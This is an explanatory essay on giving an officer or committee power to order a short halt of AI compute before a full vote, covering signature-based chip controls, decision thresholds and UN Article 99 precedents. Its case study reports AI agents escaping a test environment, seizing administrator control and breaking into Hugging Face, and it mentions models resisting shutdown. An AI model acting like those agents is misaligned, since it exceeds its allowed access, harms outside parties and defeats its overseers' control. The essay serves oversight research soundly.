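# Emergency authority to order a short halt of AI compute before a full vote

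## What a provisional halt of AI compute would be

A provisional halt of AI compute is a time-limited stop to specified AI computing, ordered before the *full body* votes. The full body is the council, assembly or board whose vote a halt would normally require. The power to order a provisional halt could belong to an *emergency officer*, a single official who can act alone, or to a *standing committee*, a small group that is always on call and acts for the full body. The full body would then have until a fixed date, the *ratification deadline*, to act on the halt.

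No international body holds such a power today. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes the computing infrastructure behind advanced AI as largely unregulated. It proposes a worldwide "pause button" but does not assume that institutions are ready to run it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) drafts a treaty with an Executive Council whose first members would be the United States and China, but acknowledges that the political will for it does not yet exist.

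### Compute and where it sits

*Compute* is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Al Ramiah and colleagues distinguish FLOP, the number of floating-point operations in a training run (the long computation that produces a model), from FLOPS, the number of such operations a chip or cluster can perform per second. Running a finished model to answer requests, called inference, also takes a great deal of compute. According to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and training, and the other half to inference for around a billion users. Switching off a developer's chips would therefore stop both its work on future models and the products that people already use.

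Large-scale AI computing is concentrated in a few places for technical reasons. Scher and colleagues note that frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips. In a large training cluster, the chips must exchange data very quickly, which favours putting them on one site. In late November 2026, Epoch AI was tracking 99 AI data centres with a combined capacity of 15.7 gigawatts for computing hardware, more than New York City's peak electricity demand. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, holds the equivalent of about 1.475 million Nvidia H100 processors. Epoch AI estimates that the record for a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

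Ownership is concentrated too. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, while OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of the hardware they use. An authority that wanted to halt frontier work would therefore deal mostly with a few companies, and the United States has more of the large sites than any other country. The rest of the compute would be harder to reach. In September 2026, the 86 sites listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44% of global AI compute, so more than half was at sites the group had not mapped.

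### What an authority could stop

The narrowest halt applies to a service, such as a chatbot or an interface that outside customers pay to use. It cuts off the public but lets the developer keep running the model internally. A halt on a model goes further by forbidding anyone to run its weights, the numbers that training produced. Its effect in practice depends on how many copies exist and whether the authorities can find them.

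Halting a training run prevents a new model but does not affect models that already exist. Scher and colleagues would prohibit runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) argues that once developers have trained a dangerous system, limits on training matter less and governments have to restrict inference. It treats post-training, the further adjustment of a model after its main run, as a separate activity that may need its own restrictions.

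Closing a data centre is cruder, because one facility can run many workloads for different users at once (Epoch AI, *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, 2026). An authority that cuts the power to end one training run may therefore end other users' work as well, but it may have no more precise option. In *Recent work on AI workload verification* (2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, David (in Somerville) expects that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for verifying what chips are doing are not ready.

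The broadest target is the chip. Manufacturers could build controls into the hardware so that the same rule applies to every chip of a given type, wherever it is and whoever rents it. Al Ramiah and colleagues give the example of hardware that shuts down a large cluster, remotely or automatically, once it exceeds a set threshold.

### Buterin's soft pause

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a control of this last kind in January 2025. In *d/acc* (2025) he asked what regulation he would support if AI risk were high and the most powerful systems perhaps five years away. His first choice was legal liability. If he became convinced that the world needed something stronger, he would want the capability to impose a *soft pause*, a cut of about 90–99% in worldwide available compute for one to two years at a critical period, to give humanity time to prepare. He argued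 that a year of work in "wartime mode" can be worth a hundred years of complacency.

Buterin mentions simpler routes, such as registering hardware and verifying its location, and then a cryptographic one, in which each piece of industrial-scale AI hardware would contain a trusted chip. The chip would let the hardware keep running only if it received signatures every week from all three of a set of major international bodies, at least one of them without military affiliation. A signature here is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can produce and that any device can check. An *authorization signature* is one that a chip must receive periodically, or it stops running or slows down. In Buterin's version the signatures are the same for every device, and the hardware could also require proof that the signers had published them on a blockchain, a public ledger. There would then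 be no practical way to authorize one machine without authorizing all the others.

He argues that people would want a slower transition if near-superintelligent AI began to do things that risked catastrophic damage, and that until then the ability to cut compute would do developers little harm. He thinks hardware will remain a useful target as technology changes, because the quality of AI has depended heavily on compute through several generations of technology. Reducing compute by a factor of 10 to 100 could decide whether humans win a fast contest with a runaway system. He aims to cut 90–99% of compute rather than all of it so that the scheme can leave consumer laptops alone and avoid forcing draconian measures on small countries. He also counts the nuisance of going online every week as a merit, since it would discourage anyone from extending the scheme to consumer devices.

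The all-or-nothing property matters to Buterin mainly for political reasons. Governments tend to exempt their own militaries from safety rules, and he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause a superintelligence disaster. Such exemptions are harder to make when all devices depend on the same signature than when a shutdown is ordered by law.

That argument holds only for hardware that contains the trusted chip, and Buterin would fit it only to new equipment. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Suppose the world's installed stock grows at the same pace and every new industrial chip comes with the trusted chip from some date. Older chips would then make up a tenth of the total after about two and a half years, and a hundredth after about five. Signatures alone therefore could not achieve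 a 90% cut until years after a decision to start. The wait could be longer, because Barnett and colleagues rated hardware-enabled controls in 2025 as lacking functional prototypes. Buterin calls the pause a temporary stopgap, because a laptop will probably be able to do what a supercomputer could do five years earlier.

Vitalik Buterin has continued to distinguish an emergency capability from a general slowdown. According to Inshorts' *Vitalik Buterin rejects Sanders' call to pause AI data centres*, he objected that US Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed pause on large AI data centres could hurt smaller and decentralized projects, and he gave priority to controls that can sharply cut compute if risks escalate. A soft pause would last far longer than a provisional halt, but the same mechanism could impose either, by withholding signatures for a year or for a week.

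### Halting by order and halting by withheld permission

In an ordinary shutdown, an authority issues an order and an operator cuts the power or the network connection. Under the signature scheme, the machines need regular approval to keep running, and someone can halt them by declining to give it.

*What even is an AI kill switch?*, Hall's September 2026 article for Scientific American, collects expert views on shutting down AI. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the RAND Corporation, considers it technically trivial to cut off one site by unplugging a cable, but almost impossible to cut off AI globally. Mark Nitzberg, who directs the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, suggests that the authorities send a keep-alive signal to each data-centre chip every minute. Buterin proposes a weekly signal. If the authorities refused to send the signal, chips would keep running until the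 next one was due, so a longer interval could delay the halt.

The two methods also tend to fail in opposite ways. An order must pass from the authority to a government or company, and then to the staff of each site. If anyone along the way refuses or delays, the chips keep running, so the likely error is a *missed halt*, a failure to halt when the danger was real. Chips that depend on permission stop if any signer fails to sign, whether because it refuses, loses its key or is hit by a cyberattack, so the likely error is a *false halt*, one that no danger justified.

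Buterin's scheme requires signatures from all three bodies to keep the world's chips running, so any one body can stop them by not signing, even if the other two sign. In general, if a scheme has *n* signers and requires *k* signatures, *n − k + 1* refusals cause a halt, which means one refusal under three-of-three and two under two-of-three.

An accidental failure to sign has the same effect as a deliberate refusal. Suppose, for illustration, that each body independently misses its weekly signature one week in a thousand. The three bodies owe 156 signatures a year, so under three-of-three the yearly chance of an accidental halt is 1 − 0.999^156, or about 14%. Under two-of-three, two bodies would have to fail in the same week, and the yearly chance falls to roughly 1 in 6,400. Buterin's view that the capability would burden developers little before it is used therefore depends on very reliable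 signers, or on a grace period that his post does not describe. The signature requirement doesn't limit how long a halt lasts, and under three-of-three a single body can prolong one indefinitely by refusing to sign.

The scheme also doesn't settle who decides inside each body. If staff must sign every week unless their council votes otherwise, a halt still requires a vote. If a director can choose whether to sign, that director is effectively an emergency officer with power over every equipped chip in the world. A *co-signature* is the consent of a second official or institution, without which an emergency order has no effect. It adds to the number of people who must agree to stop, whereas Buterin's three signatures add to the number who must agree to continue.

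### Acting before the vote

Somebody will make the first decision in an emergency whether or not a treaty names them. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (November 2026), Buterin attacks a plan he attributes to the blogger Scott Alexander, in which the more safety-minded companies race ahead of the rest and then agree among themselves to pause when real danger is near. That plan has no full body, and the firms with the most at stake choose when to pause. These firms also have a reason not to, because, as Vermeer told Hall, shutting down a system disrupts its owner's operations and weakens its competitive position, so the owner has reason not to use a switch even where one would be trivial to build. If a public body is to decide instead, it needs a rule for the hours or days before its members can vote, which either authorizes someone to halt computing in that interval or requires everyone to wait.

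The case for delegating the decision to halt is speed. Barnett and colleagues consider a shutdown relatively straightforward while a dangerous AI system remains inside data centres. Once it has spread widely across personal computers and other machines, they are unsure that anyone could shut it down, and the measures they list for further research include disabling parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic-pulse weapons. If a system can spread in less time than a council needs to meet, a vote to halt may come too late to work. An officer or a small committee could act while the system is still in data centres. The full council could reverse the halt afterwards if it was a mistake, but it could not recall a system that had escaped.

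But the power to order a halt could be used in error or abused. As Nitzberg points out, whoever orders a halt may have to do so before having all the information, and a mistaken one would reach well beyond the laboratory that caused the alarm. Epoch AI found in 2026 that much of the world's AI compute is not used by the top frontier developers, so an all-or-nothing stop would fall heavily on businesses and researchers with no part in the emergency. An official could also halt computing to help a favoured country or company, or threaten a halt to extract concessions. Scher and colleagues admit that the far-reaching international regime they want would open some paths to authoritarian abuse, although they judge the present course riskier. In the post that describes his pause button, Buterin warns that the centre "is often itself the source of risk", and a person who could stop most of the world's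 industrial AI hardware by not signing would be a very powerful centre.

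## Deciding whether a vote would be too slow

Speed justifies acting before a full vote only if the vote causes the delay. Halting an AI system that has started doing something dangerous takes five steps. Somebody notices the danger (detection) and works out which system is causing it and where that system runs (attribution). An authority chooses to halt it (decision). The order reaches the people or devices that can carry it out (transmission), and the chips stop (physical stop). Letting an officer or a standing committee act before the full body votes shortens only the decision step.

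Letting an officer order a halt helps only when the officer can act in time and a full vote cannot. Let *W* be the time from the start of the danger until a halt no longer works, for instance because the system has copied itself to computers that nobody can find. Let *D* be the time the decision takes, and *R* the time the other four steps take together. A halt succeeds if *R + D* is no more than *W*. Suppose *W* is five days, the full body needs three days to meet and vote, and an officer needs an hour. If *R* is one day, the vote comes in time, so the officer isn't needed. If *R* is three days, the vote comes a day late, but the officer's order comes in time. If *R* is six days, both come too late, and better monitoring would do more good than emergency powers. In practice the steps overlap, since the full body can start to assemble before anyone has traced the source, and this narrows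 the range of cases in which delegation matters.

In *The Law of Stop* (2026), the legal scholar Oren Perez makes a similar point about court orders against botnets (networks of hijacked computers). Even if the judge works quickly, harm can continue while investigators detect the threat and look for a way to disrupt it. Decisions can also take time when a single agency has the power to make them. After the second Boeing 737 MAX crash, in March 2019, China's aviation regulator grounded the aircraft on 11 March, Europe's on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration on 13 March.

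A halt order can be sent and carried out quickly when it targets a service that one company hosts. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Anthropic could not sort users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. It had 90 minutes to comply, according to an Axios headline that Perez cites. Stopping chips at many sites is harder, because the authority must first know where they are. Barnett and colleagues rated data-centre controls and the tracking of chips through manufacturers' shipments as technically ready in 2025. They gave their lowest rating to chips that report their own location.

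### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform people use to share AI models and datasets. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that outside investigators counted about 1,200 agents communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Most of the steps can be timed from dates both companies have published. The timeline below follows the technical report OpenAI published in August.

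| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to unusual activity. Staff trace it to a cybersecurity test and advise that the run need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an internal service fails, OpenAI discovers that agents had taken administrator control of it, and takes it offline. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet. |
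| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion. |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to agents' activity inside its own systems. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face and stops the tests. |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI shuts down the family of models that drove the attack. |

*More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's own reconstruction, which covers activity from 9 July to the afternoon of 13 July. The attack ended when the security team cut the attacker's network access, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026), a secondhand summary. Several security tools had produced alerts by then, but nobody raised their priority or connected them while the attack was running.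 The agents spread through the company's systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) leaves open whether the attacker used a company's hosted model or an open-weight one, which anybody can download and run. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents four days after that disclosure and a week after the intrusion had ended. It had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data, so the two companies were in touch for three days without knowing they were dealing with the same incident. They realized this when they compared stolen credentials. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its public statement of 21 July that Hugging Face had already begun containment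 when their teams connected.

Deciding to stop was the shortest step. OpenAI's agents were on the internet for 11 days before the alert of 19 July. OpenAI took about another day to attribute the activity, and it stopped the tests the day it found the link. The physical shutdown took longer. OpenAI reported that all work on the model family was shut down by 23 July, stopped all training and inference of the main model on 25 July, and found and shut down one more version on 29 July. It was working at its own pace, without an outside order, so these dates do not show how quickly a company could comply with one.

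An emergency officer would have had the most time on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in. The source was known by then, and stopping one test would have been enough. But OpenAI had no obligation to pass on the alert, and an officer who heard of it would still have had to disagree with the staff who judged a stop unnecessary. A council that could meet within two weeks would also have had time to vote. The officer's main advantage at that point would have been practical, since few councils would convene over an alert about a single test.

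The case for delegation is stronger on 5 July, when OpenAI knew that agents had taken control of an internal service. It resumed testing two days later with new restrictions. An officer who received that finding could have kept the tests halted until someone outside the company had checked the repairs. Only six days remained before the break-in, so a body that needs a week to vote would have been too late. OpenAI has since acknowledged that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also reports that the leaders responsible for incident response did not then understand why the agents' communication with one another mattered, and an outside officer relying on the company's reports might not have understood this either.

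During the break-in, Hugging Face could report an attack by AI agents but could not name their developer, so the officer could have halted either every large developer or none. A general halt, as in all-or-nothing schemes such as Buterin's, has the advantage of not requiring attribution. But it would have stopped every developer's work to end an intrusion that Hugging Face contained by cutting off access to its own network. If the attacker had been running an open-weight model on a few rented or private machines, a halt aimed at large sites might have missed it. By the time OpenAI had identified the agents as its own, an order could have sped up the shutdown of the remaining models but could not have prevented the break-in.

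Given these dates, a faster decision would have helped only if someone had also reported and understood the early warnings. Better detection could change that, because the vote would then account for more of the delay. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses, which examines models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If the company's own hindsight estimate is right, a similar emergency would leave roughly a day to act, which is enough for an officer or the company's staff but probably not for an international council.

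### What stopped AI systems in earlier incidents

Perez looked for a broader pattern in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near harms. He used the May 2026 version, which contained 1,480 incidents and predates the attack on Hugging Face. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his coding rules, then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. For each incident, the models recorded whether AI was central to the harm, what, if anything, stopped the system, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Perez resolved disagreements using rules he had set in advance and decided the hard cases himself.

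He excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213. In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was causing harm. He didn't count a product's withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. Of the 241 stops, 76 were private decisions, such as a developer taking a chatbot offline. Agencies or executives ordered 58, courts ordered 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. Technical cutoffs inside the system, the nearest thing to a kill switch, were the least common, at 32.

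Perez then examined what was missing in the 972 incidents without a stop. He classified none as impossible to stop in principle. In 340, someone could have stopped the system but didn't. The other 632 could have been stopped in principle, but 506 lacked legal or institutional authority and 126 lacked technical capacity. One of his examples of missing authority is COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending. Critics documented its errors for years, but no institution had the job of suspending it. His example of missing technical capacity is a Tesla that drove under a lorry in 2016 because its cameras did not distinguish the trailer from the bright sky.

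The proportions are reversed for the systems most relevant to an emergency halt. Perez found that technology was missing in 30 of 35 such gaps involving agentic systems, which pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision, and in 51 of 64 involving physical harm. An official with new legal powers could not have stopped most of these. But 23 of the 30 agentic cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so these cases are weak evidence of what would happen in a data centre.

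The legal share is also less certain than the 80% figure. Before Perez resolved their disagreements, the two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the retained incidents, but on whether a stop was feasible in only about 60%. He has no measure of agreement for the finer choice between missing authority and missing technology. Perez counted deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms as legal gaps, although he accepts that platforms cannot reliably screen such material in advance. A reader who gave that limitation more weight would move many cases to the technical side. Perez also rechecked 24 incidents on which both models had agreed, chosen because they were difficult or important, and changed five. The database includes only reported harms, so it may omit stops that prevented a disaster.

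Perez did not measure how long each step took, so we cannot tell from his study how often a slow decision was to blame. A lack of authority is also not evidence for delegation in particular, because a law could give the missing power to a council that votes. The 340 incidents in which someone could have stopped a system but left it running resemble OpenAI's choice of 27 June, and giving one more person the power to act would help only if that person was more willing to use it. Perez argues that courts and agencies are least able to deal with a catastrophe that unfolds faster than they can act. That is plausible, but his data can hardly test it, because only two of the 1,213 incidents involved a system that resisted being stopped, and one of those was a robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer.

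### How long a halt takes when permission must lapse

The method of halting can take longer than the vote. Under Buterin's weekly authorization signatures, chips run until the current signature expires, even if the signers immediately refuse to issue another. If an alarm comes at a random moment, the wait ranges from zero to seven days and averages 3.5.

According to OpenAI, the agents in the Hugging Face intrusion went from running code on a single machine to having high-level access across several of the company's computer clusters in under 13 hours. A permission that expires weekly has about an 8% chance (13 in 168) of expiring within any given 13 hours.

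Weekly expiry also reduces what delegation can achieve. If an officer can decide immediately and a council takes two days, both decisions take effect at the same expiry whenever the current permission has more than two days left. The officer therefore saves no time in five cases out of seven. In the other two, the signers issue another week's permission before the council votes, and the chips run seven days longer than they would have under the officer. The average saving is two days.

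A fast halt therefore needs shorter permissions or a way to revoke the current one. Daily signatures would cut the average wait to 12 hours and the longest to 24, but they would also give the signers more chances to fail. In the earlier three-of-three example, with the same failure rate per signature, daily signing would raise the yearly chance of an accidental halt from 14% to about 67%. A grace period for late signatures would prevent many of these accidents but would delay every deliberate halt by the length of the grace period.

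Revocation means sending chips a signed message that cancels a permission before it expires. It could take effect within minutes, but only on chips that receive the message and are built to obey it. A chip that is offline, or whose operator blocks the message, keeps running until its permission expires. The two mechanisms could be used together, so that revocation quickly stops the chips it reaches and expiry later stops the others.

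### When acting before the vote is worth the cost

Even when only an officer could act in time, the officer must still decide whether an uncertain alarm justifies a halt. The simplest rule compares expected losses. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real, *C* the loss from halting until the full body votes, and *L* the loss that the halt would avert. The expected loss from waiting is *p × L*, while the loss from halting is *C* whether or not the danger is real. The officer should halt when *p × L* is greater than *C*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C/L*.

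A firm that earns $50 billion a year would forgo about $0.96 billion if it were halted for a week until the full body voted. If the halt would avert a loss of $100 billion, the threshold probability of real danger for ordering it is 0.96/100, or about 1%. An officer who thought the probability was 2% should halt the firm, even though 98 of every 100 such halts would be false alarms.

The firm's revenue is a poor measure of *C*. It somewhat overstates the firm's own loss, because the firm saves electricity and some customers will come back later to do the same work, but it leaves out the cost to everyone who depends on the service, such as businesses that cannot operate and hospitals or software teams that have to improvise. If those costs were ten times the lost revenue, the threshold would rise to about 11%.

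*L* is easy to overestimate, because it covers only the loss that the officer prevents by acting before the vote. If the full body could still avert the disaster a week later, the early halt gains little. Suppose a real danger would become unstoppable before the vote in one case out of five, and an early halt would prevent half of the $100 billion loss in those cases, because the rest has already happened or comes from copies elsewhere. The early halt then averts $10 billion on average when the danger is real, and the threshold rises from about 1% to about 10%.

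Alarms also recur. If an officer received one alarm a month, each with a probability just above 1% of being real, and halted the firm every time, the firm would stop for 12 weeks a year and lose about $11.5 billion in annual revenue. The danger would be real about once every eight years. By the formula, the halts would still be worthwhile. But customers would leave a service that stopped every month, and after enough false halts governments might ignore the next order or abolish the office. The harm from each halt therefore depends on how many came before it, which a calculation for a single alarm leaves out.

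The hardest number to obtain is *p*. Perez notes that experiments in which models resist shutdown show that this behaviour is possible, but not how often it happens in the real world. An officer facing a new kind of event has no past record to help distinguish a 0.5% risk from a 2% one, yet in the example those two figures lead to opposite decisions. The rule is also unreliable for extreme losses. If *L* is $10 trillion, the threshold falls to about one in 10,000, so almost any alarm that someone can describe as catastrophic would justify stopping the firm.

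The calculation is more reliable for comparing halts of different sizes. Pausing one experiment is far less disruptive than stopping a whole company, so much weaker evidence can justify it. OpenAI has adopted a rule of this kind since July. If its safety, security and research teams receive a severe alert and cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that it is false, they are expected to pause the activity that caused it.

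## Power to raise the alarm or power to order a halt: Article 99 of the UN Charter

A full body that worries about slow votes can speed them up without letting anyone else order a halt. It could authorize an official to warn its members of a danger, require them to meet, or recommend a particular halt. Each of these powers would shorten the delay before a vote, but the halt would still have to wait for the vote unless the official could order it.

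| Power | What the official can do | Delay it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn | Tell members about a danger | The time before members learn of it | Members ignore the warning, or a developer uses it to hide evidence |
| Convene | Make the full body meet | The time spent persuading members to meet | Members meet but cannot agree |
| Recommend | Propose a specific halt that nobody has to obey | The time spent working out what to stop | Operators refuse, or comply with a mistaken proposal |
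| Order | Stop specified computing before the vote | The whole wait for a vote | A false halt or abuse, with immediate costs to others |

In the earlier example, a council that needed three days to decide voted a day late. Suppose it spends the first day waiting for a member to request a meeting, the second assembling and the third debating. An official who can convene the council saves the first day, and the vote comes just in time. If there were one day less, members would have to assemble, debate and vote on the day of the alarm. The official needs the power to order a halt only when even a same-day vote would be too late.

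A recommendation can sometimes work before any vote, because operators may comply voluntarily. The Director-General of the World Health Organization, for example, can declare an international health emergency and issue non-binding recommendations. But an AI company that expects its competitors to keep their compute running has a reason to wait for a binding order.

### What Article 99 gives and withholds

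The UN Secretary-General holds the best-known power to convene. Under Article 99 of the UN Charter, the Secretary-General "may bring to the attention of the Security Council" a matter that "in his opinion may threaten the maintenance of international peace and security". The Council's duty to respond comes from its own rules of procedure. Under Rule 3, first adopted in January 1946, the Council's president "shall call a meeting" when the Secretary-General acts under the article (Sievers and Daws, 2026, *As Secretary-General candidates are encouraged to act under Article 99*). Rule 3 sets no deadline for the meeting.

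The words "in his opinion" leave the judgement to the Secretary-General alone. The Charter sets no standard of proof and requires no co-signature, and no court or committee reviews the decision. The Secretary-General can act before a danger has fully developed, because the matter need only be one that "may threaten" peace, and is also free to stay silent.

Article 99 deliberately went further than the League of Nations' rules, under which the Secretary-General could summon the Council in an emergency only if a member state asked. The great powers included an independent right to raise the alarm in the proposals they drafted at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944, and the San Francisco conference kept it in 1945. Delegates there considered making it a duty to report threats, but left this to the Secretary-General's discretion. Proposals to widen the power did not pass.

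Article 99 lets the Secretary-General raise an alarm and start a meeting of the Security Council. The Secretary-General has no vote there, and cannot order a government to do anything or impose a temporary measure while members deliberate. The drafters left temporary measures to the Council, which may call on the parties to comply with them under Article 40.

### From alarm to result

In the Congo crisis of 1960, the Security Council acted so quickly that an official with the power to act before it voted would have saved less than a day. On 13 July, Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld asked the Council's president for a meeting at 8.30 that evening, after the newly independent Congolese government had requested UN help. According to Sievers and Daws, he told members that he was acting under Article 99 and on his own initiative. Before morning, the Council had called on Belgium to withdraw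 its troops and authorized Hammarskjöld to send military assistance, by eight votes to none with three abstentions. The first UN troops arrived on 15 July.

A year later Hammarskjöld used the article to hurry a vote. The Council was already debating the fighting between France and Tunisia at Bizerte when he appealed to it on 22 July 1961. According to Sievers and Daws, he argued that immediate action could not wait for members to agree on how to conclude the debate. That day the Council called for a ceasefire and for all forces to return to their original positions, pending the end of its debate. France, which could have vetoed the resolution, did not take part in the vote.

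The Bizerte vote suggests a way to speed up a decision without delegating it. A council responsible for AI compute could vote within hours on a halt of a few days, then take longer to decide whether to extend it. Before they have all the facts, members may accept a short halt more readily than a long one. They would still have to be reachable, and enough of them would have to agree.

The hostage crisis in Iran shows the limits of even a unanimous vote. Militants had held US diplomats in Tehran for three weeks when Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim asked for an urgent meeting on 25 November 1979. The Council met two days later. On 4 December it unanimously called for the hostages' release, but the Soviet Union later vetoed sanctions, and Iran held the hostages until January 1981. Waldheim could speed up the Council's decision but could not enforce it. A vote to halt compute would likewise fail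 if the government hosting the chips refused to carry it out.

Secretary-General António Guterres's use of Article 99 in December 2023 led to a meeting and a vote but no decision. He wrote to the Council on 6 December, two months after the war in Gaza began. His letter (United Nations, 2023) described a humanitarian system close to collapse and appealed for a ceasefire. The Council had been discussing the war for weeks, so he adapted the Charter's wording and warned that the war "may aggravate existing threats". Sievers and Daws conclude that he was drawing attention more to the need to act than to the need to meet.

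The Council met on the morning of 8 December and voted on a ceasefire resolution later that day. The United Arab Emirates had begun drafting the resolution before the letter but circulated it to other members only afterwards, so the letter may have sped up the vote. Thirteen of the fifteen members voted in favour and the United Kingdom abstained. The United States voted against, and because it is a permanent member, its vote alone defeated the resolution.

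The letter may still have had some effect outside the Council. On 12 December the General Assembly, where no state has a veto, called for a ceasefire by 153 votes to 10, but its resolution did not bind the parties. The Security Council first demanded a ceasefire on 25 March 2024, 110 days after the letter. A voting body may have good reasons to reject an official's request, and a veto does not show whether the alarm was right. But an official who can only convene the body has no further power to use once a member has blocked the vote.

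### Why counts of its uses differ

JURIST's *Article 99 of the UN Charter* (2024) counts the 2023 Gaza letter as the fourth formal and explicit use of Article 99, while an article in the journal *JUSTICE* counts it as the seventh. Sievers and Daws have found totals ranging from four to more than a hundred, because people disagree about what counts as a use. Of the letters they quote, only the Gaza letter names Article 99. Hammarskjöld's Congo letter repeated the language of Article 99, but he cited it by number only when he addressed the Council. Waldheim's letter on Iran referred to his responsibility under the Charter.

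Secretaries-General have not always been consistent about whether they had invoked Article 99. Trygve Lie, the first Secretary-General, told the General Assembly in September 1950 that he had invoked it over Korea that June, although the United States had requested the Council meeting and Lie had not cited the article there. Javier Pérez de Cuéllar sent a letter on Lebanon in August 1989, which led to a meeting the same day, and described it as his first use of the power. But he wrote in his memoir that he had used it two other times, one of which nobody has identified. Guterres wrote to the Council about violence in Myanmar in 2017, then said he had not formally invoked the article.

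Waldheim may have had a practical reason to be vague. In March 1976 he wrote privately to the Council's president about the civil war in Lebanon without citing Article 99. The New York Times suggested at the time that he was avoiding a formal meeting, which Article 99 would have made compulsory and which Arab governments opposed. The Council held no formal meeting on Lebanon for the rest of the year. Such ambiguity would be dangerous in an emergency halt, because operators need to know whether they have received a warning or an order. Giving each a fixed form would remove the doubt but also rule out a discreet alarm.

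### Why Secretaries-General rarely use it

Sievers and Daws attribute the caution mainly to political risks. A Secretary-General who invokes the article and gets only a meeting may look ineffectual. Members may take an alarm as a criticism of their own inaction, and the publicity can hinder quiet diplomacy. By December 2023 the Council had voted on seven draft resolutions about Gaza and adopted one, so another appeal could also seem redundant.

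When a secretary-general invokes Article 99 for one crisis, people ask why others did not qualify. Some observers were uneasy that Guterres had invoked it for Gaza but not for Sudan. *Why is the UN secretary-general so worried about Gaza but not Ukraine?* (Goldschmidt, 2024) made the comparison with Ukraine. Al Jazeera's *UN secretary-general invokes Article 99 on Gaza* reported that Israel's ambassador, Gilad Erdan, called the letter "more proof" of bias against his country. An officer who halted one company's chips after leaving another's running would face similar accusations, with more money at stake.

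Secretaries-General also have easier ways to reach the Council, so the small number of formal uses of Article 99 understates how often they have raised an alarm. Boutros Boutros-Ghali, Kofi Annan and Ban Ki-moon never formally invoked the article, but they regularly alerted members in reports, briefings and private meetings. In 2002 Annan's spokesperson said that the Secretary-General and the Council worked so closely that a phone call had replaced the formal letter. Security Council Report's *In Hindsight* (2019) describes briefings that began under the British presidency in November 2010 as in the spirit of Article 99.

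The appointment process may add to the Secretary-General's caution. The General Assembly appoints the Secretary-General on the Security Council's recommendation, which any permanent member can veto. A Secretary-General who wants a second term therefore depends on governments that an alarm might embarrass. An emergency officer who needed the full body's support for reappointment would have the same reason to stay silent.

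The Security Council encouraged greater use of Article 99 in resolutions in 2001 and 2014. At General Assembly hearings in April and June 2026, all six candidates to succeed Guterres faced questions about how they might be more active, including by using the article. Despite this encouragement, a Secretary-General who raises the alarm still faces the political consequences.

### What the analogy supports

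The argument for letting one person convene the full body is that a needless meeting costs little. As before, let *p* be the probability of real danger and *L* the loss that a halt would avert. Let *M* be the cost of an emergency meeting and *q* the probability that members will then vote for a halt in time. The meeting is worth calling when *p × q × L* is greater than *M*. If a meeting costs $1 million, a halt would avert a loss of $10 billion, and there is one chance in ten that members will vote for it in time, the official should convene them when the probability of real danger is above 0.1%. In the earlier example, with the same $10 billion at stake, an officer needed a probability of about 10% to justify halting a large firm for a week.

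An official can therefore reasonably call a meeting on evidence far too weak to justify a halt. The calculation leaves out the credibility lost through repeated alarms, which seems to be the larger harm, judging by the history of Article 99. But it explains why the Charter's drafters could accept one person's opinion as enough to raise an alarm, and why it would be much harder to defend stopping other people's computers on the same basis.

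Sievers and Daws judge that genuine worry lay behind each case they describe, which is some evidence that one official can be trusted to set an agenda. It is much weaker evidence that an official could be trusted to order a halt, because the power to call a meeting offers little to anyone who wants to abuse it. A UN Secretary-General cannot use that power to stop a rival's business or extract a payment. The International Seabed Authority is a closer precedent for a provisional halt, since its Secretary-General can take temporary measures before its council acts.

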